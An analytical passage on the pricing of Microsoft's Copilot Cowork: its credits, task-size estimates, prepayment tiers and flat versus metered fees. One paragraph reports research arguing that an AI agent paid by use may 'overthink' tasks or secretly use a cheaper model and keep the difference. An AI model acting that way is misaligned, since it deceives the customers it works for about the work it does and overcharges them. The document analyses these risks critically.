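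Microsoft's reporting has also become less detailed. In September it announced a new structure that puts Azure and Microsoft 365 in one division, Agents and Infra, which has quarterly revenue of $76.8 billion. GitHub Copilot now counts towards the Microsoft 365 business line, and Hood said it was the main source of growth from usage-based products there. She expected usage-based billing to spread more slowly outside coding.

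Microsoft has published customer numbers for Cowork, but not its revenue or costs. In July, Nadella said thousands of customers were paying for Cowork. In October, he said the number of Copilot customers using credits had grown by over 75% during the quarter. Some of that growth may have come from Copilot's Code and Autopilot features, which also use credits.

### Customers' bills

Businesses were already struggling with AI bills when Cowork went on sale. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after encouraging employees with a leaderboard that ranked teams by how much AI they used. It then set a limit of $1,500 per employee per month for each tool. Microsoft faced similar pressure as a customer. Angelo cites a report in The Verge that Microsoft had begun cancelling most of its direct licences for Claude Code six months after opening the tool to thousands of employees.

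At Microsoft's Ignite conference in November, Judson Althoff, who runs the company's commercial business, demonstrated how he had used Copilot to research and outline a talk, build the slides and a spreadsheet, and program a 3D demo. He had also set up an agent to keep everything current. This took two hours of his time and about 10,000 credits, or $100. Shelton (2026) calculates in *Meter Made* that if one in ten employees at a company of 6,000 did as much every week, the credits would cost $3.12 million a year. Copilot licences for all 6,000 would cost $2.16 million.

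Few employees program a 3D demo every week, so $100 is probably high for a typical session. Millward reported that new Copilot Business subscriptions, which are for smaller companies, come with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month when bought through resellers. Althoff would have reached that limit in about 48 minutes if he used credits at a steady rate.

At the same event, Suleyman said that executives keep telling him their spending on tokens is "going through the roof". He offered cheaper Microsoft models as the answer. Shelton objects that this lowers the price of each token but does not reduce the number of tokens people use.

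## The Copilot Credit and the price of a task

Cowork customers pay in Copilot Credits and never see a price per token, so cheaper tokens help them only if Microsoft passes on the saving. Microsoft lists a credit at one cent and has published estimates of how many credits typical tasks use, but it has not published a formula that would let a customer check a charge.

Microsoft charges for its metered AI services in Copilot Credits. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026), customers use them to pay not only for Cowork but also for custom agents made in Copilot Studio and for AI features in Dynamics 365, the company's software for sales, finance and customer service. An organisation has one pool of credits for all of these, so a budget meant for Cowork can run short when another department starts using agents.

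A Copilot Credit does not buy a fixed number of tokens. Under per-token pricing, a customer knows how many tokens a cent buys, such as 2,000 input tokens for Claude Opus 4.8.

### The four inputs

Microsoft calculates the price of each task from model use, context retrieval, tool calls and runtime. Model use covers the AI models that do the reasoning and writing. Context retrieval is the search through emails, files, meetings and past interactions for material relevant to the task. Tool calls are the actions Cowork takes, such as sending an email or updating a document. Runtime is the cloud service that keeps the agent working.

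*Budget Microsoft Copilot Cowork with confidence*, a guide from Witivio, which sells Copilot services, gives a request to prepare for a customer meeting as an example that uses all four components. Context retrieval finds the emails, meeting notes, customer records and support incidents. The model assesses the state of the deal and writes the documents. Tool calls create the files and email a summary to two colleagues, and the runtime keeps the task running until it is finished.

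Microsoft's guide gives no rate for any of the four inputs in Cowork. The nearest public prices are for other products:

| Input | Nearest public price |
|---|---|
| Model use | $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.8, bought from Anthropic |
| Context retrieval | A variable number of credits when a custom agent queries Work IQ |
| Tool calls | 0.1 credits each when a custom agent acts through Work IQ |
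| Runtime | 8 cents an hour for agents that Anthropic hosts |

If Cowork's rates are close to these, 20 tool calls and half an hour of runtime add about 6 cents to a task. Nearly all of the price would come from the models and retrieval. Microsoft doesn't explain how it separates those two charges. When Cowork finds an email, the model reads it, perhaps 20 times, and that reading could count as context, model use or both.

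### No public formula

Microsoft does have rates for the four inputs. In June it compared the cost of Cowork with that of Anthropic's Claude Cowork. According to a footnote in its launch post, Microsoft calculated its own costs from "variable rates" and internal logs, and Claude Cowork's from public prices. An outsider could repeat only the Claude Cowork calculation.

The launch post, the guide and Microsoft's billing overview give no rate for converting tokens or minutes into credits. NPI (2026), which advises companies on technology purchases, likewise found in July that Microsoft gives example scenarios instead of fixed prices per task.

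Redress Compliance's *Copilot Credits* warns that no clean conversion exists, because a credit covers more than the model. The consultancy guesses that a medium task uses 80,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, which would cost 50 cents at Opus 4.8's list prices. In June, Microsoft estimated that such a task would cost $4 to $6. Either Microsoft charges several dollars for everything besides the model's list price, or the task uses about ten times as many tokens as Redress Compliance assumes. The second explanation probably accounts for a good part of the gap, since agents reread their context at every step, but the published figures fit both.

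Without a formula, customers also can't tell whether a task used more credits because it was harder or because Microsoft raised the rate. Microsoft could charge more credits for the same work while keeping the price of a credit at one cent.

### Light, medium and heavy tasks

For planning, Microsoft sorts tasks into three sizes, which it says it observed during the Frontier preview:

- A light task uses a few sources and limited reasoning, and produces at most one output. Microsoft's example is a weekly status update drafted from the employee's calendar and priorities.
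- A medium task draws on several sources, needs structured reasoning and produces two or more outputs, as in preparing for a customer meeting.
- A heavy task gathers material widely, needs deep reasoning and produces many outputs. The example is an analysis of six months of product usage data for a company's leaders.

The examples don't fit the definitions perfectly. TrustedTech's *Is Copilot Cowork Worth It?* describes the customer meeting task as producing one briefing document, not two outputs. The number of files is therefore a weak guide to a task's size, and the amount of material Cowork has to read is probably a better one.

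Task sizes do not determine the price. If Microsoft charged exactly the model's list price, the 20-step task described earlier would cost $1.84 with ideal caching, which is light by the launch post's ranges, and $7.25 without caching, which is heavy.

Microsoft published at least three sets of estimates in June 2026, all in credits:

| Microsoft's estimate | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
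| *Copilot Credits Guide*, June version | 70–200 | 400–600 | 1,500 or more |
| Launch post | 100–300 | 300–700 | over 700 |
| Estimator spreadsheet | 100 | 500 | 1,200 |

The guide's figures come from TrustedTech, a reseller that copied its table. The launch post's figures come from another reseller's summary of Microsoft's announcement. Cloud Factory copied the same ranges but has medium tasks starting at 400 credits, so one of the two may have made a mistake. Penn, who built a calculator on top of the spreadsheet, gives its figures in *How Much Will Microsoft Copilot Cowork Actually Cost?*

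In July, Microsoft raised the guide's starting point for light tasks from 70 credits to 100 and lowered the one for heavy tasks from 1,500 to 700, according to the *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026) by Licensing School, a company that tracks Microsoft's licensing documents. The change probably brought the guide into line with the launch post rather than making heavy tasks cheaper. The June version had gaps between its ranges, so a task of 1,000 credits fell into no size category. From July that task counted as heavy, and its price was still $10.

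Published figures disagree partly because some consultancies still quote the June ranges. Another set, of 125, 500 and 2,500 credits, circulated after the launch. Bismart, a data consultancy, traces the 2,500 figure to a calculator on GitHub and points out that the spreadsheet Microsoft links to uses 1,200 for the same category.

That calculator, *Copilot Cowork Estimator*, is headed "Microsoft AI Workforce" and labelled as a tool for partners, the companies that sell and install Microsoft's products. It attributes its default figures to Frontier customers' usage as of 27 May, about three weeks before the launch. But it is hosted on a personal account and includes an instruction for partners to validate final pricing before sharing it, so the 2,500 figure is weaker evidence of Microsoft's position than the guide or the spreadsheet. The launch post's ranges are the best choice for a budget,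 because the guide has given the same limits for light and heavy tasks since July.

Those ranges are becoming outdated because they predate the cheaper Opus 5.5. They also assume Opus 4.8 for every task, although the GitHub calculator itself recommends the less expensive Sonnet 4.6 for light and medium tasks. Licensing School's notes on the September and October versions of the guide mention no new figures for ordinary Cowork tasks.

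The September version added estimates for apps, which customers in the Frontier programme can build by describing them to Cowork. Microsoft expects a simple app to take 250 to 450 credits to build and a complex one 700 to 1,350 or more. The app then uses credits every month while it runs. A small team's form may use 10 to 50 credits a month, but an app for a whole business unit could use 3,000 to 5,000, or $30 to $50.

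### Tasks and prompts

Microsoft prices each task, meaning a whole conversation, but tells customers to estimate costs by prompt. The guide's table is headed "task types", yet the instructions are to multiply the number of prompts by an average price per prompt.

The task and prompt counts match only if every conversation has a single prompt. If an employee asks for a meeting briefing, then has Cowork correct a figure, then asks for a shorter version, that is one task and three prompts. A company that counted it as one medium prompt would budget 500 credits and leave out the cost of the two follow-ups.

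Even a short follow-up can be expensive because the model processes the conversation again, and Microsoft doesn't explain how to estimate the size of one. Witivio says customers can type /cost in Cowork to see the total credits a session has used. Because that total covers the whole conversation, a company that enters it as the price per prompt should count each conversation, rather than each message, as one prompt.

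### Four user types and one employee's month

Microsoft also divides employees into four types according to how they used Cowork in the preview. Corporate knowledge workers mostly compare documents, follow up on meetings and summarise research. Customer-facing workers plan accounts and draft proposals, and technical workers review files and map how systems depend on one another. Managers and senior leaders ask for decision briefs and project summaries.

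For each type, the monthly estimate is

credits = users × (L × l + M × m + H × h)

where L, M and H are the numbers of light, medium and heavy prompts per user, and l, m and h are the credits for one prompt of each size. The organisation's total is the sum over the four types. Microsoft supplies this calculation as a spreadsheet, the Customer Cowork Estimator. Licensing School's *Scout renamed to Autopilot* describes how a customer enters the number of users and of light, medium and heavy tasks, and gets back an average price per user per month.

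The table shows an illustrative month for one employee, with one prompt per task. The credits per task come from the higher set of figures that circulated after launch.

| Size | Tasks | Credits each | Total credits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 | 125 | 2,500 | $25 |
| Medium | 8 | 500 | 4,000 | $40 |
| Heavy | 2 | 2,500 | 5,000 | $50 |
| Total | 30 | | 11,500 | $115 |

The $115 usage charge in the table and the $30 licence add up to $145 a month for this employee. With the credits in Microsoft's spreadsheet, the usage charge for the same 30 tasks would be $84. If each of the ten larger tasks needed one follow-up that cost as much as a medium prompt, the $115 charge would rise to $165.

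Redress Compliance argues that heavy tasks determine the budget and that doubling the light ones would barely change it, but in its own example doubling them would raise the bill by almost a quarter. The example has 200 employees who each run 20 light tasks at about 135 credits, 10 medium tasks at about 500 and 2 heavy ones every month, for about $271,000 a year. That is roughly 11,300 credits per person per month, of which medium tasks use 44%, heavy tasks 32% and light tasks 24%. Heavy tasks are the largest item in the table above only because they are listed at 2,500 credits each. At the spreadsheet's 1,200, medium tasks would cost more in total.

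Other estimates are higher. The *Copilot Cowork cost calculator* from CCP, an Australian technology company, uses CCP's own assumptions, which range from 8,225 credits a month ($82) for a manager to 22,800 ($228) for a technical worker. Bismart starts from Microsoft's data on preview customers and estimates more than $164,000 a year for 60 users, or about $228 per user per month. It cautions that people experimented more freely in the preview than they will when their employer is paying.

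### Paying as you go or a year in advance

With pay-as-you-go, Microsoft bills an organisation at the end of each month for the credits it has used, at one cent each and with no commitment. With the pre-purchase plan, called P3, the organisation buys a pool of credits at a discount, and any left after one year expire. If the pool runs out sooner, the organisation can buy more credits or continue on pay-as-you-go.

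Because the credits expire, the discount saves money only if the organisation uses enough of the pool. If the pool's list price is P, the discount is d and the share of credits used is u, prepaying costs (1 − d) × P and paying only for the credits used costs u × P. Prepaying is therefore cheaper when u is greater than 1 − d.

| Credits in the pool | List price | Discount | Price paid | Share to use before prepaying saves money |
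|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | $3,000 | 5% | $2,850 | 95% |
| 1.5 million | $15,000 | 6% | $14,100 | 94% |
| 3 million | $30,000 | 7% | $27,900 | 93% |
| 15 million | $150,000 | 8% | $138,000 | 92% |
| 30 million | $300,000 | 10% | $270,000 | 90% |
| 75 million | $750,000 | 12% | $660,000 | 88% |
| 150 million | $1.5 million | 14% | $1.29 million | 86% |
| 225 million | $2.25 million | 17% | $1.87 million | 83% |
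| 300 million | $3 million | 20% | $2.4 million | 80% |

The bottom tier offers little saving. An organisation that uses all 300,000 credits saves $150 compared with pay-as-you-go, but one that uses only 80% of them pays $450 more. Most companies are too small to use the top tier. At 11,500 credits per person per month, it would take about 2,200 employees to use 300 million credits in a year.

The 80% threshold for the top tier is also too low, because it compares the pool only with pay-as-you-go. A large company could instead buy 225 million credits at 17% off and pay list price for anything beyond that. The 300 million pool is cheaper than this option only if the company uses more than about 278 million credits, or 93% of the pool. A company unsure of its use is usually safer buying a pool somewhat smaller than its forecast, because if it runs out, it loses only the discount on the extra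 credits.

Forecasting a year of use is difficult when the number of credits per task can change. If Microsoft moves Cowork to cheaper models and passes on the savings, each task will need fewer credits and more of the pool may expire. Sharing the pool with Copilot Studio and other services reduces this risk, because they can use credits that Cowork doesn't. TrustedTech advises at least 60 to 90 days of pay-as-you-go before any commitment. This is sensible for Cowork because its preview data came from people who weren't paying.

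Cloud Factory also lists a monthly option of 25,000 credits for $200, a 20% discount without a large commitment. It labels this P3, but the price matches that of a capacity pack, an older Copilot Studio product. Licensing School reported in July that Microsoft was gradually removing capacity packs from its licensing documents. A company that still has packs would need to use more than 20,000 of the 25,000 credits each month to pay less than it would with pay-as-you-go.

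## Charging by user, by use or by result

Microsoft charges for the resources a Cowork task uses, so the customer pays even when the task goes wrong. Other AI services charge by the user, by the token or by the successful result. The billing unit determines who pays for a long run, a failed run, or a month in which nobody uses the product.

### Four units of charge

Under a per-user licence, the seller pays for long and failed runs, and the customer pays for employees who never open the product.

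Token pricing reverses this. The customer pays for every extra step and retry, but an idle month costs nothing.

Customers who pay by metered task, as in Cowork, face the same risks as those who pay by token, and also pay for searches, tool calls and runtime. If they prepay for credits, they can lose money in an idle month because unused credits expire.

Metering can also charge a fixed price for each answer or action. For some agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft charges 1 credit for a "classic" answer, 2 for one generated by AI and 5 for an action, according to Collab365's *Microsoft starts metering Copilot agents and Cowork with pay-as-you-go credits*. Microsoft pays for the extra processing if the model has to read more than usual before answering, but the customer still pays for wrong answers.

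With a per-result fee, the customer pays only if the work passes an agreed test. The seller pays for work that fails, so it has to set the fee high enough to cover that cost.

| Unit | Who pays for a long run | Who pays for a failed run | Who pays for an idle month |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Seller | Seller | Customer |
| Token | Customer | Customer | Seller |
| Metered task | Customer | Customer | Seller, or customer if prepaid |
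| Successful result | Seller | Seller | Seller |

The table leaves out the time an employee spends setting up the task and checking the result, which the customer loses whenever a run fails. Ten minutes of work by someone who costs $60 an hour comes to $10, twice the price of a typical medium task in Cowork.

### An unusable slide deck

Mark Wilson, who works for the British IT company Node4, described failures of this kind in his June 2026 article *Copilot Cowork just got a price tag*. He wrote that some of his most expensive Cowork tasks had been unsuccessful. He could use the content from the chat, but the slides "were not up to scratch". He would have asked an agency about a rebate for unusable work, but "AI billing doesn't work like that".

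Wilson was writing during the grace period, so his employer had not yet paid for any of this. He was also unsure of his costs, because one estimating tool put his last month "well into three figures" and Cowork's own /cost command gave about half as much. But he was right that Microsoft's charges don't depend on quality.

Suppose a deck like his uses 1,500 credits, which cost $15. With Cowork's pricing, the company pays the $15, and more if the employee asks Cowork to fix the slides. Token pricing would have the same effect. If the licence covered the work, the company would pay nothing extra.

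With a per-result fee, the charge would depend on whether the deck counted as a failure. Wilson used some of the content, so a seller could reasonably argue that the task had partly succeeded. The contract would need a rule for such cases.

Charging by result builds the cost of failed attempts into the price of successful ones. If each attempt costs c and a share s of attempts succeed, a customer paying by use who keeps trying pays c/s on average for each usable result. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, the best combination of model and harness passed 67% of document tasks. At that rate, a deck that costs $15 per attempt costs about $22 per usable deck. A seller paid by result would have to charge about $22 per usable deck to earn as much, but customers whose decks failed would pay nothing.

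The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But a task that an agent has failed once is probably harder than average, so retrying it until it succeeds costs more than c/s. Customers who pay by use and have unusually difficult work would therefore gain the most from a per-result price, though sellers also have the most reason to refuse it to them.

### When the seller runs the meter

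A company that charges by tokens or metered tasks measures its own work, and it earns more when the measurement is higher. Economists call this moral hazard, because one party can profit from actions that the other pays for but can't observe.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) analysed the problem for token pricing. A customer sees the text of an answer but not how the model divided it into tokens, and most text can be divided in more than one way. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same text.

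One safeguard would be to require providers to disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, because many false divisions would then look implausible. The researchers proved that finding the longest division that still looks plausible is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. In tests on 600 prompts, a simple method let a provider overcharge by up to 11.2% with a small Llama model. The overcharge fell to 0.28% when the model had to choose from a narrower range of likely tokens. All these tests used a setting that makes output unusually random, so the overcharge on routine business documents would probably be small.

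The study shows that providers could overcharge in this way, but does not show that any of them do. It proposes charging per character instead, which customers can count. The researchers prove that only prices based on characters remove the incentive to misreport, among prices that add up a charge for each token. The provider's profit margin would then vary between answers, because some text needs more tokens per character.

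Customers could instead check the token counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a statistical test that looks for misreporting as answers accumulate. But in *Token Inflation* (2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues found that the auditing methods they studied could not guarantee honest bills, because the provider supplied the evidence. The problem is worse for reasoning tokens, which customers pay for but often can't see. Hoque and colleagues recommend evidence that the provider doesn't control, such as a record from secure hardware or a rerun by a third party.

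Better records need not slow the service much. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a system that uses signed receipts to link each charge to a particular model call. The system added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, which would hardly matter in a task that takes minutes. Its guarantee is only as reliable as the underlying evidence, so it only partly solves Hoque and colleagues' problem.

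### What the research means for credits

Cowork customers can check even less of their bill than customers who pay by the token. Without a published formula for converting tokens into credits, they could not verify a bill in credits even if they had an accurate token count.

The miscounting trick with "Damascus" matters less here, because a seller with unpublished rates can raise them instead. Charging per character wouldn't help much either, because the customer never sees most of the text in a long task.

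Wasted work is a more realistic concern than fraud. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) argues that an agent paid for its computing has an incentive to "overthink" simple problems, or to secretly use a cheaper model and keep the difference. If Microsoft earns a margin on every step, unnecessary steps increase its profit. A fixed fee reverses the incentive, and *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that subscriptions can encourage sellers to accept lower quality to save costs.

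Microsoft also has reasons to keep tasks short, since customers can limit their spending or choose another agent. In its launch post, Microsoft advertised Copilot Cowork as costing 30–40% less per prompt than Claude Cowork with Anthropic's connector to Microsoft 365. Microsoft staff made 125 test runs of 12 prompts, using Opus 4.8 in both products.

Half of that comparison rests on Microsoft's internal logs, a weakness this research warns about. It also doesn't show what a customer with an Anthropic subscription would pay, and it compares prompts rather than usable results. If Copilot Cowork is 35% cheaper per prompt, it is also cheaper per usable result as long as its success rate is more than 65% of Claude Cowork's. That seems likely when both use the same model, but Microsoft did not publish success rates.

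### Paying for results

Charging by result gives the seller a reason to avoid waste. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of different incentives in a simulation, using a software-repair agent and a second language model that played the employee supervising it. When the researchers told the simulated employee to keep asking for more work, the agent used 21,100 tokens per task and solved 48.8% of the problems. When they told it to get a correct result at low cost, the agent used 9,400 tokens per task and solved 48.2%.

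On the hardest problems, however, the success rate fell from 39.8% to 25% because the economical supervisor stopped too soon. Since the researchers prescribed both kinds of behaviour, the simulation shows what happens if people supervise agents in these ways, but not whether a change in billing would make them do so.

A seller paid by result could have a similar reason to stop early. Suppose a usable deck is worth $200 to the customer and earns the seller $22. Another $4 of computing would raise the chance of success by ten percentage points, which is worth $20 to the customer but only $2.20 to the seller, so the seller would rather stop. Per-result pricing therefore suits routine work better than difficult work.

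Someone also has to judge the result. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies how to reduce the cost of judging by starting with a cheap check and paying for a thorough one only when needed. For a slide deck, software could check that the file opens and the charts match the spreadsheet, but a person would still have to decide whether the argument is good. If a manager paid $60 an hour spends 15 minutes on that, the review costs as much as the $15 deck.

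The employee who judges the work may also have the wrong incentives. Xu and colleagues suggest giving employees a share of the value of good work and fining those who approve bad work. For the expected fine to match the damage, the fine has to equal the damage divided by the chance of an audit. If a bad deck costs the company $500 and the company audits one deck in ten, the fine would be $5,000, and few employees would agree to use Cowork on those terms.

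Customer service is an easier market for this kind of pricing because a conversation has a clear end. Intercom, which makes customer service software, introduced its Fin agent in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved conversation. A conversation could count as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help, so Intercom may have charged for some conversations in which the customer gave up. Salesforce launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation, regardless of how long it lasted or whether the agent solved the problem.

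*Teaming Up with AI* reports that several prominent AI providers now promote outcome-based pricing. It warns that if a few companies come to dominate the market, only customers with enough bargaining power may be able to get such pricing. Cowork's published prices don't include a per-result option.

### Microsoft's mixture of licence and meter

Microsoft combines a per-user licence for everyday work with metered charges for longer tasks and more expensive models. In June, its billing overview covered only Cowork and the Work IQ API, which lets other agents use a company's Microsoft 365 data. The meter has since spread to much more of Copilot:

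| Date in 2026 | Newly metered |
|---|---|
| 16 June | Cowork and the Work IQ API |
| 30 September | Some features of Copilot in SharePoint, such as image generation and site analytics reports |
| October to December | Code, Autopilot and the most capable models, such as Claude Fable and OpenAI's Astra |
| November to December | Other models in Copilot Chat and Office, once a user reaches the included limit and chooses to pay |

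In September, Microsoft announced metered pricing for Code, which writes software, and Autopilot, which keeps working in the background. Customers were to get access gradually from October, according to *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model* (Asböck, 2026). Like Cowork, these features require both a licence and credits.

The November change affects people who use Copilot only for ordinary work. Each licence includes a limited amount of use of certain models in Copilot Chat, Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Previously, users who reached the limit for a model could no longer select it. Now they can switch to the automatic setting, which uses no credits, or pay to keep using the model (Topedia Blog, *Copilot Premium users can keep using AI models after reaching their limit*, 2026). The paid option appears only if an administrator has set up billing for it. A filled icon in Copilot Chat shows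 when use is being charged for.

Microsoft chooses and pays for the model on the automatic setting, so it saves money by choosing a cheaper one, but on the paid option it can earn more when the user stays with an expensive model. Microsoft also sets the included limit, and lowering it would shift more work to usage-based charges without changing the $30 licence price.

So far, metered charging has grown mostly through new features and extra use, not by moving established features out of the licence. In its licensing guidance, Microsoft promises "ongoing investments in the per user offering", but it lists only what the subscription "currently includes". Niiranen (2026), in *Protect your wallet*, found that in just over five months the credits guide grew from 12 pages to 41, and its sections on metered products from 4 to 14. Even if the licence keeps all its current features, it covers a shrinking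 share of what Copilot can do.

In November, Microsoft began limiting how much people without a Copilot licence can use Copilot Chat, starting with organisations of up to 2,000 Microsoft 365 users. It doesn't publish the limits, which can vary during the day, and administrators can't see or change them, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*.

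Employees can partly control whether the company pays extra for a bad slide deck by choosing which tool drafts it. At Microsoft's Ignite conference in November, Jacob Andreou of Microsoft called Copilot "the only way to draft a PowerPoint presentation without spinning a meter", according to Quickenden (2026), in *AI Economics*. "Only" is a sales pitch, but the distinction is useful. The licence covers slides drafted with Copilot in PowerPoint, even if they are unusable, while the company pays for the attempt if an employee gives the same job to Cowork. It makes sense to try the licensed tool first when the material is already at hand, and to save Cowork for jobs that need a long search through emails and files.

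### GitHub Copilot's different bargain

GitHub's move to usage-based billing on 1 June was a bigger change to an existing product. GitHub announced it on 27 April (Foley, 2026, *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*). Until June, subscribers had an allowance of "premium requests". A quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a user the same, so GitHub bore most of the risk of long sessions.

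GitHub (2026) cited rising costs as a reason for the change, saying it had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost" and that the old system was "no longer sustainable". This is a clearer statement about rising costs than anything Microsoft said when it launched Cowork, but neither company gave figures.

GitHub kept its subscription prices and turned each subscription into an allowance of credits worth the same amount. The result differs from Cowork's pricing in several ways:

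| | GitHub Copilot Business | Copilot Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly subscription per user | $19 | $30 |
| Metered use included | $19 | None |
| What the meter counts | Tokens | Models, context, tools and runtime |
| Rates | Published for each model | Not published |

If GitHub's rate for Claude Opus 5 matches Anthropic's list price, the $19 allowance pays for about ten of the 20-step tasks described earlier, assuming ideal caching. For existing Business customers, the allowance was $30 from June to August. Companies can pool it, so colleagues can use what one employee leaves unspent. In Cowork, an idle employee's $30 licence fee doesn't pay for anyone else's tasks.

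A GitHub customer can also check a charge against the published rates, but has to trust GitHub's token counts. GitHub treats failed work no better than Cowork does, because tokens used in an unsuccessful session still count against the customer's allowance.

GitHub subscribers who used up their premium requests could previously continue with a cheaper model. Since June, they have had to stop or pay for more once their credits run out, although code completions remain unlimited. Microsoft 365 users who reach a model's limit can still switch to the automatic setting at no extra charge.

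The change brought in money quickly. Microsoft reported "significant consumption revenue" from GitHub Copilot after June, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft adds metered AI billing alongside software seats*, and GitHub continued to add business subscribers.

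## The argument that a single flat fee could not work

Microsoft had good reason not to offer unlimited use of Cowork for a flat fee, but that doesn't justify charging for every task, starting with the first. A flat fee with a usage allowance would also have protected the company from very heavy users, and Microsoft already sells other parts of Copilot that way.

Lamanna made the case for metering on launch day to AFP, whose story Dawn published. Because people use such different amounts of computing power, he said, "there's not one overarching user license that makes sense". He called usage-based billing "the only way to make the model work", presumably meaning the business model. The full argument seems to be:

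1. Use of Cowork varies widely between users.
2. Each extra task costs Microsoft real money.
3. No single fee therefore suits both light and heavy users.
4. Tiers or quotas would not solve this.
5. So Microsoft has to charge by use.

Lamanna stated the first and third steps, and the second comes from AFP's own explanation of the change. Nobody in the story argues for the fourth step, but the "only" in the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

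### How much use varies

Use clearly varies. In its launch post, Microsoft describes a team that had Cowork compare nearly 4,000 files across two versions of a product, while another employee may only want a weekly status update. The heaviest users Lamanna described to Axios are far above Microsoft's planning range.

GitHub's customers vary at least as much. Liu and colleagues identified five types of user, whose average token use per message differed about 48-fold. When GitHub began charging by use in June, some developers' monthly costs rose from $29 to nearly $750, according to the Miami Herald's *Microsoft changes Copilot pricing model*. These cases reached the press, so they are weak evidence of what the typical customer pays.

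A flat fee depends on the average, and therefore on how many heavy users there are. Microsoft has not published that. Suppose a light user costs Microsoft $10 a month, a heavy user costs $500, and h is the share of users who are heavy. The fee at which Microsoft breaks even is then

$10 + $490 × h

The fee is $10.49 if one user in 1,000 is heavy, $14.90 if one in 100 is, and $59 if one in ten is. Microsoft might have covered the $10.49 with a modest increase in the price of the $30 licence, but adding $59 would nearly triple that price.

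Microsoft presumably knows from the preview roughly where Cowork falls in this range, though even that data may not reliably predict paid use.

### What an extra task costs

A flat fee can work even when usage varies widely. Some office workers send far more email than others, but their employers pay the same for each of them because one more email costs almost nothing.

The classic analysis of this problem is Oi's *A Disneyland Dilemma* (1971), which examines two-part tariffs, which combine an entry fee with a price per unit. According to the summary in *Perfect Price Discrimination is not So Perfect* (Hsu and Kiefer, 2005), the seller earns most when the unit price equals marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The entry fee then collects the benefit that the customer would otherwise keep.

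Suppose ten tasks are worth $100 in total to a customer and cost Microsoft $3 each to run. Microsoft could charge $3 per task and an entry fee of up to $70. If it charged $5 per task, the customer would skip any further task worth $4, even though it would cost only $3 to run. If it charged nothing per task, the customer would run some tasks worth only $1, which would still cost Microsoft $3 each.

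Disneyland once sold tickets for individual rides. It later switched to a high admission fee with no charge per ride because an extra ride costs the park almost nothing, according to Managerial Econ (2021). The same reasoning supports charging for each use of an agent, since the 20-step task described earlier costs $1.84 at Anthropic's list prices even with ideal caching. The second premise therefore holds for now.

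Cowork uses the two-part pricing Oi studied, with a $30 monthly licence and a charge for each task. Judson Althoff described it similarly on launch day in Microsoft's *Achieving success with AI* (2026), with the licence as the "foundation" and Cowork adding consumption charges on top. Outsiders can't tell whether the per-task charge is close to marginal cost without knowing Microsoft's costs and rates.

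Oi's rule is also less simple when customers differ. An entry fee that captures most of the benefit to a heavy user will drive light users away. According to the lecture notes *Oi's Disneyland Dilemma*, a seller that wants to serve more customers charges more than marginal cost per unit, and in one of Oi's examples it still prices out about a quarter of buyers. But Cassou and Hause (1999) found in *Uniform Two-Part Tariffs and below Marginal Cost Prices* that with two types of customer, a unit price below marginal cost is the most profitable choice in a wide range of cases. The theory therefore supports charging something for use when use is costly, but subsidising use can also be profitable.

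The obvious objection to the second premise is that tasks may get cheaper, as Microsoft predicts. If costs in the example fell by 80%, a light user would cost $2 a month and a heavy user $100. The heavy user would still cost 50 times as much, but the gap in dollars, which is what matters for a flat fee, would be smaller. With one heavy user in ten, the break-even fee would be only $11.80.

People may respond to falling costs by giving agents more work. If the heavy users ran five times as many tasks, serving them would cost $500 again. Gartner's forecast of larger workflows supports this possibility, so falling costs weaken the second premise but do not clearly refute it.

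### One fee for 100 users

With 90 light users and ten heavy ones, Microsoft's costs are $900 plus $5,000, or $5,900 a month. At the break-even fee of $59, each light user pays $49 more than they cost and each heavy user pays $441 less.

If people buy for themselves, some light users will decide that Cowork isn't worth $59. Suppose 30 of them leave. The remaining 70 users cost $5,600, so the fee has to rise to $80. If that drives out another 30, the fee rises to $132.50, and once the last light users leave, it reaches $500. Economists call this adverse selection, and it can also make health insurance unaffordable when healthy people stop buying it.

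A flat fee drives away light users only if they are free to leave and Cowork is worth less to them than the fee. Their decision doesn't depend on what their use costs Microsoft. If Cowork saves someone an hour a month and their time is worth $60 an hour, a $59 monthly fee is just about worth paying, even if their tasks cost Microsoft only $10.

Adverse selection is weaker when an employer buys for everyone. A company with exactly this mix of 100 employees would pay $5,900 under either a flat fee or metered pricing at cost. Its light users can't leave, and the company has no reason to mind that some employees subsidise others.

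But employers can choose who gets a licence. If the company bought $59 licences only for its ten heavy users, it would pay $590 for work that costs Microsoft $5,000. Microsoft could prevent this by requiring a licence for every employee, though companies that wanted to start with a few licences would dislike that.

Companies also differ in their share of heavy users. If 2% of a retailer's office staff are heavy users, its office staff cost an average of $19.80 each. At a consultancy where 30% are heavy users, the average is $157. A flat fee of $59 would suit the consultancy but would be about three times the retailer's average, so the retailer might leave. Microsoft could set a separate fee for each large customer based on the previous year's use, as insurers do with employers. That would be harder for a new product with no past use to go on, and impractical for thousands of small businesses.

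Even when employers buy the subscriptions, a flat fee also gives employees no financial reason to avoid wasteful tasks, because extra tasks are free. In the example, the ten heavy users might run twice as many tasks next year, which would raise the break-even fee from $59 to $109 even if no one left.

### Why customers like flat fees anyway

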